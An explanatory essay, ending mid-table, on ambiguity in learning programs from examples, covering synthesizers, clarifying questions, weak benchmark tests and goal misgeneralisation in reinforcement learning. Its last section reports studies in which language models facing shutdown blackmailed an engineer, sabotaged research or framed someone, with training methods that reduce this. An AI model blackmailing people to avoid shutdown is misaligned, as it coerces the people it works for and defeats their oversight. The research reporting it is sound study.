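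Part of the reason is that people differ. The teaching model described only 70% of the showing group better than the doing model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching* likewise found consistent differences between people. Some reasoned about the learner's beliefs without being told to, while others relied on simple rules that took less effort.

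Giving the robot a model that predicted people's paths more accurately didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that better predictions can lead to worse inferences. In their example, goal B is twice as common as goal A in the data, but the robot wrongly assumes that they are equally common. One behaviour occurs equally often under both goals, so a robot with an accurate model can't tell which goal the person has. A less accurate model overestimates how often the behaviour occurs under B, so the robot favours B and is right two times out of three. With the right prior, the accurate model would also have led the robot to favour B.

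These results don't carry over directly to programming by example, because the literal robot had a model of its user. It assumed that people take efficient paths, so it could infer something about the colours even from an ordinary path. A literal synthesizer has no such model. If someone in the four-cell game shows cells 1 and 2 at random, and all segments are equally likely to be her target, then each of the four remaining segments is right a quarter of the time. L1 gives segment 1–2 too high a probability, but it is right as often as L0. It does worse than L0 only when people's examples suggest a different target from the one they have in mind, as when someone teaches "last item" with two lists of four items. In the replays, L1 identified more targets than L0 even from the examples people had given to the literal robot.

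### Teachers who misjudge what the learner considers

A user may be trying to teach and still choose examples that a pragmatic synthesizer will misread. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 20 people learned that a machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on top of it. The other three of the five blocks made no difference. Each person then wrote at least three examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine. They wrote 8.2 examples on average and gave a rating of 6 out of 7 for their confidence that a learner would succeed.

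Ten learners saw each set, 200 in all, and 52% could describe the rule. Another 42 people realised that a combination of blocks mattered but named the wrong one, and 45 had a different kind of rule in mind. Some of these 45 thought that the distance between the blocks mattered, or that their letters had to spell an English word.

Aboody and colleagues used a Bayesian learner to test whether the examples were poor. When its hypotheses included only rules about one block or a pair of blocks, 15 of the 20 sets identified the right rule. When they also included rules such as "B and either C or E", only five did. The learner's assumption that the teacher was helpful made little difference. With the smaller set of rules, a learner that treated the examples as random gave the right rule a probability of at least 95% for 13 teachers instead of 15, and needed about one more example.

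The researchers then showed the same examples to 200 new people, who had first seen two similar machines that also depended on which blocks were on top. Of these, 75% described the rule correctly. The number who described the wrong kind of rule fell from 45 to 7, while the number who named the wrong blocks hardly changed. The new learners had also had some practice, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the results suggest the teachers chose good examples for the rules they thought a learner would consider, and didn't think of the others.

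A synthesizer's user is likely to make the same mistake. L1 treats the examples she leaves out as evidence, but if she has never thought of "return the fourth item", L1 can't infer whether she wants it from her failure to rule it out. The second experiment suggests fixing this by restricting the learner to the kinds of rule that people expect, which doesn't require modelling the teacher.

### How far users adapt

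Pu and colleagues argue that the synthesizer's model doesn't have to match people's habits from the start, because people can quickly learn how the synthesizer interprets examples, as their participants did with corners. People also adapt to human learners. In two experiments with 312 adults, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) found that teachers adjusted their examples in response to feedback, and that learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't suit what they already knew. Milli and Dragan draw a different lesson from people's ability to adapt, arguing that a simple robot that is easy to teach may be better than one that makes elaborate assumptions about its teacher.

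Learning to choose examples for one synthesizer may not help people use another. The literal synthesizer identified 64% of grid patterns from the examples people had given to the literal robot, but only 15% from those they had given to the pragmatic one. People stopped once the robot guessed correctly, which took fewer examples with the pragmatic robot, so the literal synthesizer had less information. The factored pragmatic synthesizer also did worse than the exact one on examples that people had tailored to the exact one. Vaduguru and colleagues think this is because people had no chance to adapt to the factored one. An update that changes how a synthesizer ranks programs could cause the same problem for its existing users.

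Users also can adapt only to mistakes they notice. Participants in the grid study could see the robot's whole guess and already knew what the finished pattern should look like. A spreadsheet user sees only a preview of a few dozen rows. If the program fails only on a name in row 4,000, she gets no sign that her example was ambiguous and has no reason to choose the next one differently.

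## Resolving the ambiguity with questions and descriptions

A synthesizer can run several programs that fit the user's examples on the whole column, including rows the user never looks at. When the outputs differ on a row, it can prompt the user to choose the one she wants. Some systems also let users comment on the program itself or describe the task in words.

### Inputs that tell programs apart

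A *distinguishing input* is one on which two consistent programs give different outputs. For example, "alan Turing" distinguishes the first-letter program, which returns "a", from the first-capital program, which returns "T". "Stephen Wolfram" isn't a distinguishing input for these programs because both return "S".

Susmit Jha and colleagues proposed using such inputs to resolve ambiguity in 2010. The method is a loop:

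1. The synthesizer finds a program that is consistent with the examples.
2. It looks for a second consistent program, together with an input on which the two give different outputs.
3. It asks the user for the correct output and adds the answer to the examples. This rules out at least one of the two programs.
4. It repeats these steps until no such pair of programs exists. All the remaining programs then behave alike, so it can return any of them.

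The user only has to know the right output for each input the system shows her. She no longer has to think of awkward cases or judge when she has given enough examples.

Some distinguishing inputs rule out far more programs than others. To compare them, a system can measure its uncertainty in bits. If it considers n programs equally plausible, its uncertainty is log₂ n bits. The *information gain* of a question is how much the answer is expected to reduce this. Each program gives only one output for an input, so the formula is simple:

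information gain = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the total probability of the programs that output y, and the sum is over all possible outputs. A yes-or-no question gives at most one bit of information on average, and it gives the full bit when both answers are equally likely.

The four-cell game starts with ten segments, or 3.32 bits of uncertainty. Each cell is filled in either four or six of them, so every first question is worth 0.97 bits. If the system asks about cell 1 and learns that it is filled, six segments remain.

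| Next question | Segments left if filled | Segments left if empty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0–1, 0–2, 0–3 | 1, 1–2, 1–3 | 1.00 bit |
| Cell 2 | 0–2, 0–3, 1–2, 1–3 | 0–1, 1 | 0.92 bits |
| Cell 3 | 0–3, 1–3 | 0–1, 0–2, 1, 1–2 | 0.92 bits |

Cell 0 is the best choice because it splits the segments evenly. Always asking the most informative question identifies the segment after 3.4 questions on average, the lowest average possible with yes-or-no questions. An ideal teacher needs only 2.8 examples, but she has to know which segments the learner considers, which someone answering questions doesn't need to know.

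A question about text can yield more than one bit of information because it can have more than two possible answers. Suppose the first-letter program, the first-capital program and "always print G" are equally plausible. Asking for the output on "Stephen Wolfram" yields 0.92 bits on average, because two of the programs give the same output. Asking for the output on "alan Turing" yields 1.58 bits and identifies the program, because all three outputs differ.

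### Answering questions or reading programs

In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of question on people extracting data from text files. Their system, FlashProg, took its questions from the user's own file, so users didn't have to work out the output for an invented input. Someone extracting authors from a bibliography might have to say whether the system should highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. FlashProg turned each answer into one or more new examples.

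As many as 10³⁰ programs can be consistent with a few examples. FlashProg took the top-ranked program and made ten variants by replacing parts of it with the next-best alternatives. It then asked about the first place in the file where the program and a variant differed, without trying to find the most informative question. People in the study never needed more than five questions for any one field.

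FlashProg's second tool let users browse the programs. It described the top-ranked program in English and listed up to five alternatives for each part. Users of an earlier Microsoft tool had complained that they couldn't see what it was doing, so Microsoft added an option to display the program, but one expert user found the program hard to understand.

The study had 29 participants, all but one with some programming experience. Each extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. They used the basic interface alone for one file, with browsing for another, and with questions for the third. Three groups used the tools in different orders. The researchers counted errors at 6 to 13 places in each file where mistakes were likely.

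People made significantly fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with browsing, but that reduction was just short of significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06). The abstract calls both reductions significant. Neither tool noticeably changed how long the tasks took.

Twenty-seven participants used the questions, while only 13 opened the program viewer. Nine of those 13 didn't report using the list of alternatives, so if browsing reduced errors, it was probably not because people picked better programs. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with a program on the screen spent more time checking and noticed more mistakes. Participants rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness and browsing 4.2, on a scale from 1 to 7.

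The questions may have made people more confident in their results, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). They didn't make people significantly more willing to trust the program on other files. That caution was reasonable, because FlashProg can ask only about differences that appear in the current file. More than 50 other people started the study but left before the end, so the 29 who finished may have been unusually patient or fond of the tool.

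### Commenting on parts of a program

Programmers can read code, so they may find it easier to point at a mistake than to invent an example that exposes it. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) criticises the usual process for letting users constrain only the whole program's behaviour, and proposes letting them constrain individual parts. In *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), Peleg, Shoham and Yahav tested a version of this idea.

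In one of their tasks, a programmer wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text. She begins with a long text whose most frequent pair is "bd", but the text also ends in "bd", and the synthesizer returns a program that takes the last two letters. She adds "cababc" → "ab" and gets a program that takes the second and third letters. She adds "bcaaab" → "aa" and gets one that skips the first pair and returns the remaining pair that comes first in the alphabet. To rule this out, she needs a text whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy" → "zz".

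With the new interface, she can select the operation that takes the alphabetically first item and tell the synthesizer never to use it. She can also mark a part that every later program must keep. The interface shows the intermediate result after each step, so she can see where the program goes wrong.

Peleg and colleagues prove that examples alone often can't exclude an operation. If the correct program always outputs two letters, a programming tool could add a step that lists every two-letter piece of the output, then another that returns the alphabetically first piece. The output would stay the same because there is only one piece, so no example could distinguish the longer program from the original. The extra steps don't matter to someone who only wants correct outputs, but they matter to programmers, who may have to read and maintain the code.

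In their user study, 32 developers worked on three tasks in Scala, a programming language most of them had never used. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The ranges in the table cover the three tasks.

| Feedback people could give | Median time per round | Average number of rounds | Sessions that ended with a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 seconds | 2.5–4.5 | 28 of 33 (85%) |
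| Comments on the program only | 50–61 seconds | 10.5–22.1 | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Both | 54–96 seconds | 8.8–8.9 | 24 of 32 (75%) |

People who could comment didn't finish any sooner than people who could only give examples. In a single round, comments were much faster to give than examples, as the abstract emphasises, but people who could comment needed several times as many rounds. The group with only examples also reached a correct program most often, though with about ten people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

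Comments probably took more rounds because they usually carry less information. A good example rules out every program that gets it wrong, whereas banning an operation rules out only the programs that contain it. Across 14 tasks, even an expert who already knew the target needed an average of 5.5 candidate programs with comments and 3.0 with examples.

People still liked commenting. Those who could both comment and give examples commented about two-thirds of the time. Some in the group with only examples were frustrated by recurring operations, and one complained, "it insists on using take(5) no matter what I do". On two of the three tasks, this group accepted 19 correct programs, 18 of which were equivalents of the intended program, typically with unnecessary steps. However, the synthesizer was designed not to favour short programs, so that people would also see complicated ones. A system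 that ranks simple programs first would probably have caused less of this frustration.

### A language model that supplies the candidates

FlashProg and Peleg and colleagues' synthesizer both search small sets of operations. To ask questions about programs in Python, Chan and Cotterell use a language model to write the candidates. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. The model reads the starting examples and writes 64 programs. A language model has also generated 64 plausible inputs in advance.
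2. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs match on all 64. A group's probability is the sum of its programs' probabilities.
3. It picks the input with the highest information gain about which group is right, asks for the correct output, and discards every program that gives a different one.
4. If one group has more than half of the probability, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise it asks another question.
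5. If too few programs survive, the model writes new ones with all the answers so far in its prompt.

Grouping programs that compute the same function prevents wasted questions. A language model may write that function in a dozen ways, and a user has no reason to care which one she gets.

In step 5, the model's prompt includes the answers, which makes it more likely to write programs that fit them. The system also discards programs that don't fit, so without a correction the answers would influence the probabilities twice. To correct for this, the system weights each new program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one. In a test on 100 problems, this weighting reduced the number of examples needed with all six models and did not significantly change accuracy.

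Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. If p is the prior probability of the target's group, and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits, the algorithm stops after at most

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The guaranteed information is usually less than the expected information. The first question in the four-cell game is worth 0.97 bits on average, but the likelier answer leaves six of the ten segments and provides only 0.74 bits.

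The limit holds because an answer that provides at least γ bits multiplies the probability of the target's group by at least 2^γ, and the algorithm stops once some group's probability passes one half. Suppose the target starts with a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. That probability has to double slightly more than 19 times to pass one half. If each answer provides at least 0.9 bits, 21 answers guarantee 18.9 doublings and 22 guarantee 19.8, so the user never has to answer more than 22 questions.

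With the same prior, a learner that relies on random examples needs 338 of them to guarantee an error of at most 5%. A system that asks questions still has to compare programs on about that many inputs to give the same guarantee, but the user has to supply the output for at most 22 of them.

The algorithm will stop within the limit, but it may stop at the wrong program, because one with a higher prior than the right program may still fit every answer.

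### Results on 1,114 Python functions

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on 1,114 functions from CodeARC, a benchmark in which a system must work out a hidden Python function by asking for its outputs. They compared it with the benchmark's own method, where the language model chooses the questions and decides when to stop. Unlike the algorithm, that method could also submit two programs for checking and receive an input on which they failed. Each run started with one example and could use up to 30.

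| Model | Correct, model alone | Correct, with algorithm | Examples used, model alone | Examples used, with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

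With one starting example, five of the six models did better using the algorithm. Ministral-8B did worse, and with ten starting examples its accuracy also fell, from 26.4% to 22.6%. Without the algorithm, it was almost as accurate as the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. In 40% of its runs with the algorithm and one starting example, none of its programs fitted all the answers.

Asking questions improved accuracy for every model. Without questions, when the system returned a program from the group that was most probable at the start, accuracy was between 13.6% and 21.7%. The choice of questions mattered much less. Picking inputs at random from the 64 gave accuracies within two percentage points of those from the most informative inputs and used at most about one more example on average. Chan and Cotterell explain that a run succeeds mainly if the language model has written a correct program, which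 any sensible series of questions will then find.

The other main problem was overconfidence. For every model, the group that started with the highest probability was the right one far less often than its probability suggested. Runs that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the starting one, so the system typically asked one or two questions and stopped. (The averages in the table are much higher, apparently because a run that was left without a consistent program counts as having used all 30 examples.)

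The algorithm stops when one group has more than half of the probability, so with an accurate prior, fewer than half of these runs should end with the wrong group. But 52% to 72% of them returned a wrong program, depending on the model. Some of those programs may have matched the target on all 64 inputs and failed only on others, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Chan and Cotterell also point out that the targets, which come from programming exercises, may not be the functions people would find most plausible. The prior might be better calibrated for the rules spreadsheet users want.

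All six models are small and much less capable than the best current ones, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how well the method could work today. Applying it to a leading commercial model may be difficult, because the weighting requires the probability that the model assigns to each program, and companies may not reveal those probabilities.

No people took part in the experiment either. The system got each answer by running the hidden function, so the answers were always right. A user who mistyped one output would permanently eliminate the program she wanted.

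### Whether a model notices that it should ask

A system can ask a useful question only if it has at least two candidate programs that behave differently. A synthesizer that searches a small language can find another one even if it ranks that program very low, whereas a language model finds one only if it happens to write it.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) distinguish a task's ambiguity from a model's uncertainty in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. They call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet all the stated requirements but aren't what the person wants. A model may be uncertain about a clear task because it is too hard, or certain about a task that has several reasonable readings.

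Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that language models were worse at choosing clarifying questions than at writing solutions, perhaps because their training text contains relatively few such questions. Their method has the model write several solutions and several possible questions, then selects the question that divides the solutions most evenly. In a game of twenty questions and in code generation, this worked better than having the model think only about what to ask.

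The method treats all solutions that meet the requirements as equally likely, because the model's own preferences may not match the user's. With this assumption, Chan and Cotterell's algorithm needed between 0.3 and 2.1 more examples on average across the three models they tested, and its accuracy didn't change significantly.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also recommend questions with a few possible answers that split the candidates evenly. More answers can provide more information, but in the extreme case the system would list every candidate solution, and the user would have to read them all to pick one, which is the work the questions were supposed to save her.

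None of this helps if the model writes the same program every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested how often this happens. They used 378 short Python exercises in three altered versions: with ambiguous descriptions, with missing requirements and with contradictory ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each write ten programs for every description, then ran these on the exercises' test inputs.

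All ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the altered exercises, depending on the model and the type of alteration, but the interpretation they shared was often wrong. On 23% to 55% of the altered exercises, all ten behaved identically and failed the tests, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals.

This can happen without any deliberate alteration, as in one of the original exercises, where the task is to find the maximum value in a list that contains both numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, including decimals, but the tests expect the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, but nothing in the model's repeated answers indicated that the task was ambiguous.

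Writing more programs helps only slowly. Even with 25 programs per exercise, all of them behaved identically on 24% to 62% of the altered exercises. Ten programs that behave identically are weak evidence that a model has no other interpretation. If the model chose a different interpretation 25% of the time, ten attempts would miss it about 6% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that about 300 programs are needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that other interpretations have a combined probability below 1%. For the 378 exercises, that would have cost more than $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

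They also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs produced different outputs. A second language model, which had access to the intended program, answered in place of a user. On the ambiguous exercises, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% achieved with the original descriptions. In 23% of these exercises, GPT-4.1-mini asked no questions and returned a wrong program.

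Some of the remaining failures came after the model had asked a question. It based its questions on differences between its own programs, and those differences could be unrelated to what was wrong with them. For example, if two programs make the same basic mistake but treat an empty list differently, the model asks about empty lists. Once it has the answer, its programs all give the same outputs, so it stops asking even though they are all still wrong.

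A model that writes the same program in every sample might still recognise that the description is ambiguous if someone asked it directly, but the experiment measured only differences between programs. The researchers also created most of the ambiguity artificially, and real requests may be unclear in other ways. Still, a system that asks only when its samples disagree will miss many of the cases where it should ask. This matches the overconfidence that Chan and Cotterell found when models inferred programs from examples.

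### Combining descriptions with examples

Descriptions and examples are often ambiguous in different ways, so each can rule out programs that the other allows. Suppose someone asks for the maximum value in a list and gives one example, in which a list of 3, 7.5 and "apple" gives 3. The example alone fits "return the first item" and "return the smallest number". The word "maximum" rules out both, while the example rules out "return the largest number". Together they point to "return the largest whole number".

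The example works so well because its input distinguishes between the two likely readings of the description. A list of 3, 7 and "apple" with the output 7 would have been just as correct, but it would have fit both readings.

Richter and Papadakis's results fit this idea. They tested two other collections of altered programming problems, whose descriptions still contained input-output examples. The models' single-attempt accuracy fell by only 2 to 13 percentage points on these, compared with 36 to 67 points on the short exercises. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller losses partly to the examples, but the collections also differ in other ways, including how the descriptions were altered.

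*DatalogBench* tested the same models on the same 136 tasks with and without an example. Every prompt contained a question in words and the names and data types of the tables. Adding one example produced a gain of 6.9 percentage points with these prompts (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 10.6) and 5.7 points with prompts that also described each table in words. The table descriptions added only 1.4 points on average, which wasn't statistically significant.

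Adding more words therefore helped less than adding one example, at least when the prompt already contained a carefully written question. The example may have clarified the question, but it could also have shown the models what the data looked like, and the average gain doesn't separate these effects.

An example can be more useful if the system also uses it to check its work. *DatalogBench* tested two coding agents that could run commands and revise their programs, with up to four attempts. After each attempt, the agents received the compiler's error message or a list of differences from the example's correct output. Codex, running GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 83.1%, compared with 53.2% for the same model answering once without an example. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, scored 86.8%, compared with 64.2%.

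Much of this gain had little to do with ambiguity. The agents fixed nearly all the programs that the compiler had rejected, and they had tools that the models answering once didn't have. The example also left some ambiguity unresolved, even combined with a written question. Roughly one in eight of the programs that reproduced the example exactly failed on other inputs. In an average run, this was about 17 of 129 programs for Codex and about 15 of 132 for Claude Code.

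## Examples as tests and as training data

The coding agents in *DatalogBench* used an example as a test when they compared a program's result with the correct output. Programmers routinely do the same, since a typical test runs a program on one input and checks that it gives the expected output. A *test suite*, or collection of tests, is therefore a set of input-output examples, and passing all of them shows only that a program is consistent with those examples.

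AI developers use examples both as tests and as training data. They run test suites to measure how well their models write code, and they train the models on examples of the behaviour they want.

### Code that passes its tests

HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises, was one of the most widely used measures in 2023. Each exercise describes a function in words and comes with an average of 9.6 tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) looked for wrong programs that pass these tests.

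In one exercise, the program must return the numbers that two lists have in common, in ascending order. ChatGPT's program sorted the numbers and then converted them into a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. It passed tests with answers such as 2, 3, 4 because Python happens to return those numbers in order even from a set. It failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1. Small numbers had caused similar coincidences in Hocquette and colleagues' experiment.

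To find more such inputs, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 demanding ones for each exercise. They generated many more by making small random changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and ran a reference program to get the correct outputs. This raised the average to 764 tests per exercise. The share of exercises that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open-source models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT now scored higher than it did.

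Most of the new tests added little. Adding six or seven well-chosen tests per exercise, for a total of about 16, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as far as the full set of 764 did. Liu and colleagues treated the selection as a set cover problem, as one can when finding a smallest teaching set.

The person who writes the examples can also get them wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference programs, although three of these were only slow. One program for checking whether a date is valid rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests had revealed the mistake.

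### Tests from real software projects

Later benchmarks use real software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. An AI agent reads a report and writes a *patch*, a change to the project's code that should fix the problem. The benchmark accepts the patch if it passes tests that the project's developers included with their own fix. The developers wrote those tests to check that fix, so they had no reason to think of all the wrong fixes that someone else might write.

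Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

They then had a language model look for tests on which a patch and the developers' fix gave different results. Such a test contains a distinguishing input, and the model found one for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference doesn't prove that the patch is wrong, because the problem report may allow both behaviours. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are wrong. (Multiplying the two percentages gives only 8.5%, so the estimate presumably also includes patches that failed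 the projects' other tests.)

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found more errors with a more aggressive search in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests so far, and added tests to reject them, much as a teacher builds a teaching set.

The new tests rejected 19.8% of the accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, the original test didn't include a database password stored as a number, so it accepted 25 patches that worked only if the password was stored as text. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

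Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details of the developers' fix that another correct patch might not have. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out all rejections from those tasks lowers the figure to 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, so the result doesn't depend mainly on the corrections.

The original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to accept every correct solution. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues' method reduced agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the original scores were much lower, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

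Software maintainers apply a broader standard than any of these tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The AI agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

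Some of the rejected patches may have given correct outputs, since a maintainer may also turn down code because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the rest of the project. Input-output examples can't express such requirements, just as they couldn't rule out the unnecessary steps in Peleg and colleagues' study.

### Reaching the coin or going right

Training a neural network also means choosing a rule that fits examples, but the rule is spread across the network's numerical settings and nobody can read it directly. Many rules may fit the training data equally well, which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called *underspecification* in 2020. Langosco, Koch and colleagues draw on that idea in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and note that people training a network may have to provide more information to determine which rule it learns.

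Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network to play by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system (the *agent*) tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The only reward came from reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

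The training levels therefore fitted both "reach the coin" and "go right". To see which rule the agent had learned, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly by the measure the researchers used in training.

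Levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing inputs for the two rules. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often, and raising the percentage reduced the misses further. Even the agent that had always seen the coin at the end hit it somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin seems to have had a little influence on its behaviour.

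The rule "go to the wall" also fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested it by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the network also has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The two parts of the network had learned different rules, neither of them the intended one.

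Other games gave similar results. In one, the agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

### How many distinguishing levels training needs

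A synthesizer that must fit every example would reject "go right" after a single level with the coin elsewhere. A network may not, because training usually stops when performance is nearly as good as possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. Suppose that scores on a level range from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1% of the levels distinguish the wrong goal from the right one, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can end with that agent.

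They tested this with a mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" fitted most levels as well as "go to the cheese". With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests also required about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough.

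Abdel Sadek and colleagues then replaced the random choice of levels with an *adversary*, a procedure that searches for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary selects more of them. The aim is similar to that of a synthesizer that asks the most informative question, but the adversary only has to find levels where the agent does badly, so it doesn't need a list of rival rules.

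In theory, this solves the problem, because an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible also comes within that margin of the best possible score on any mixture of levels. In practice, the results depended on how good the adversary was. In the game with cheese in the corner, all versions worked when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each one, worked even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But in the game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best score did worse than ordinary training.

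The method also assumes that the agent can train on the rare levels and that the reward is correct there. Both are easy to arrange in the mouse and cheese example, but someone would still have to decide the right answer for behaviour that people find hard to judge.

### Preferences that come from earlier training

When several rules fit the training data, a network's tendencies determine which one it learns, much as a prior determines which program a synthesizer picks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured these tendencies in mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of it to reach a second object. They tested the resulting 108 agents on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects.

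The agents' choices between two unfamiliar objects were fairly orderly, even though training had only rewarded them for reaching a particular object. Suppose each agent has a single score for each object and tends to choose the object with the higher score. These scores correctly predict the more frequent choice for 89.7% of the pairs that Brown and Young held back.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a similar test. Their agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both studies used image-processing networks in simple mazes, so the preference can evidently depend on details such as the particular objects or the training method.

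The agents also kept a preference for features of their first goal after training on the second, even if the two objects had nothing in common. When the objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could considerably change the agent's final preferences. The order of examples therefore affected these agents, as it did Winston's program in 1970, whereas it makes no difference in the formula for an ideal learner as long as the same programs remain consistent.

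Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, with good accuracy even for kinds of training the model hadn't covered. So generalisation can be predictable without being what the designer intended, although they have so far shown this only for objects with two visible features.

### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

The same ambiguity arises with language models, in a much less tidy form. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published tests in which models faced fictional ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and also finds compromising information about him. Some models blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or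 the models underlying these before their chat training. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

The most direct approach was to train on near-copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 conversations in which a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only those in which it behaved well. They then repeated this with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and act openly, and the replies now tended to explain the ethical reasons for the model's choice. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the replies.

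In a third set of training data, the user faces the dilemma instead. They ask for advice on a situation where they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training, averaged over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

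| Training data added | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
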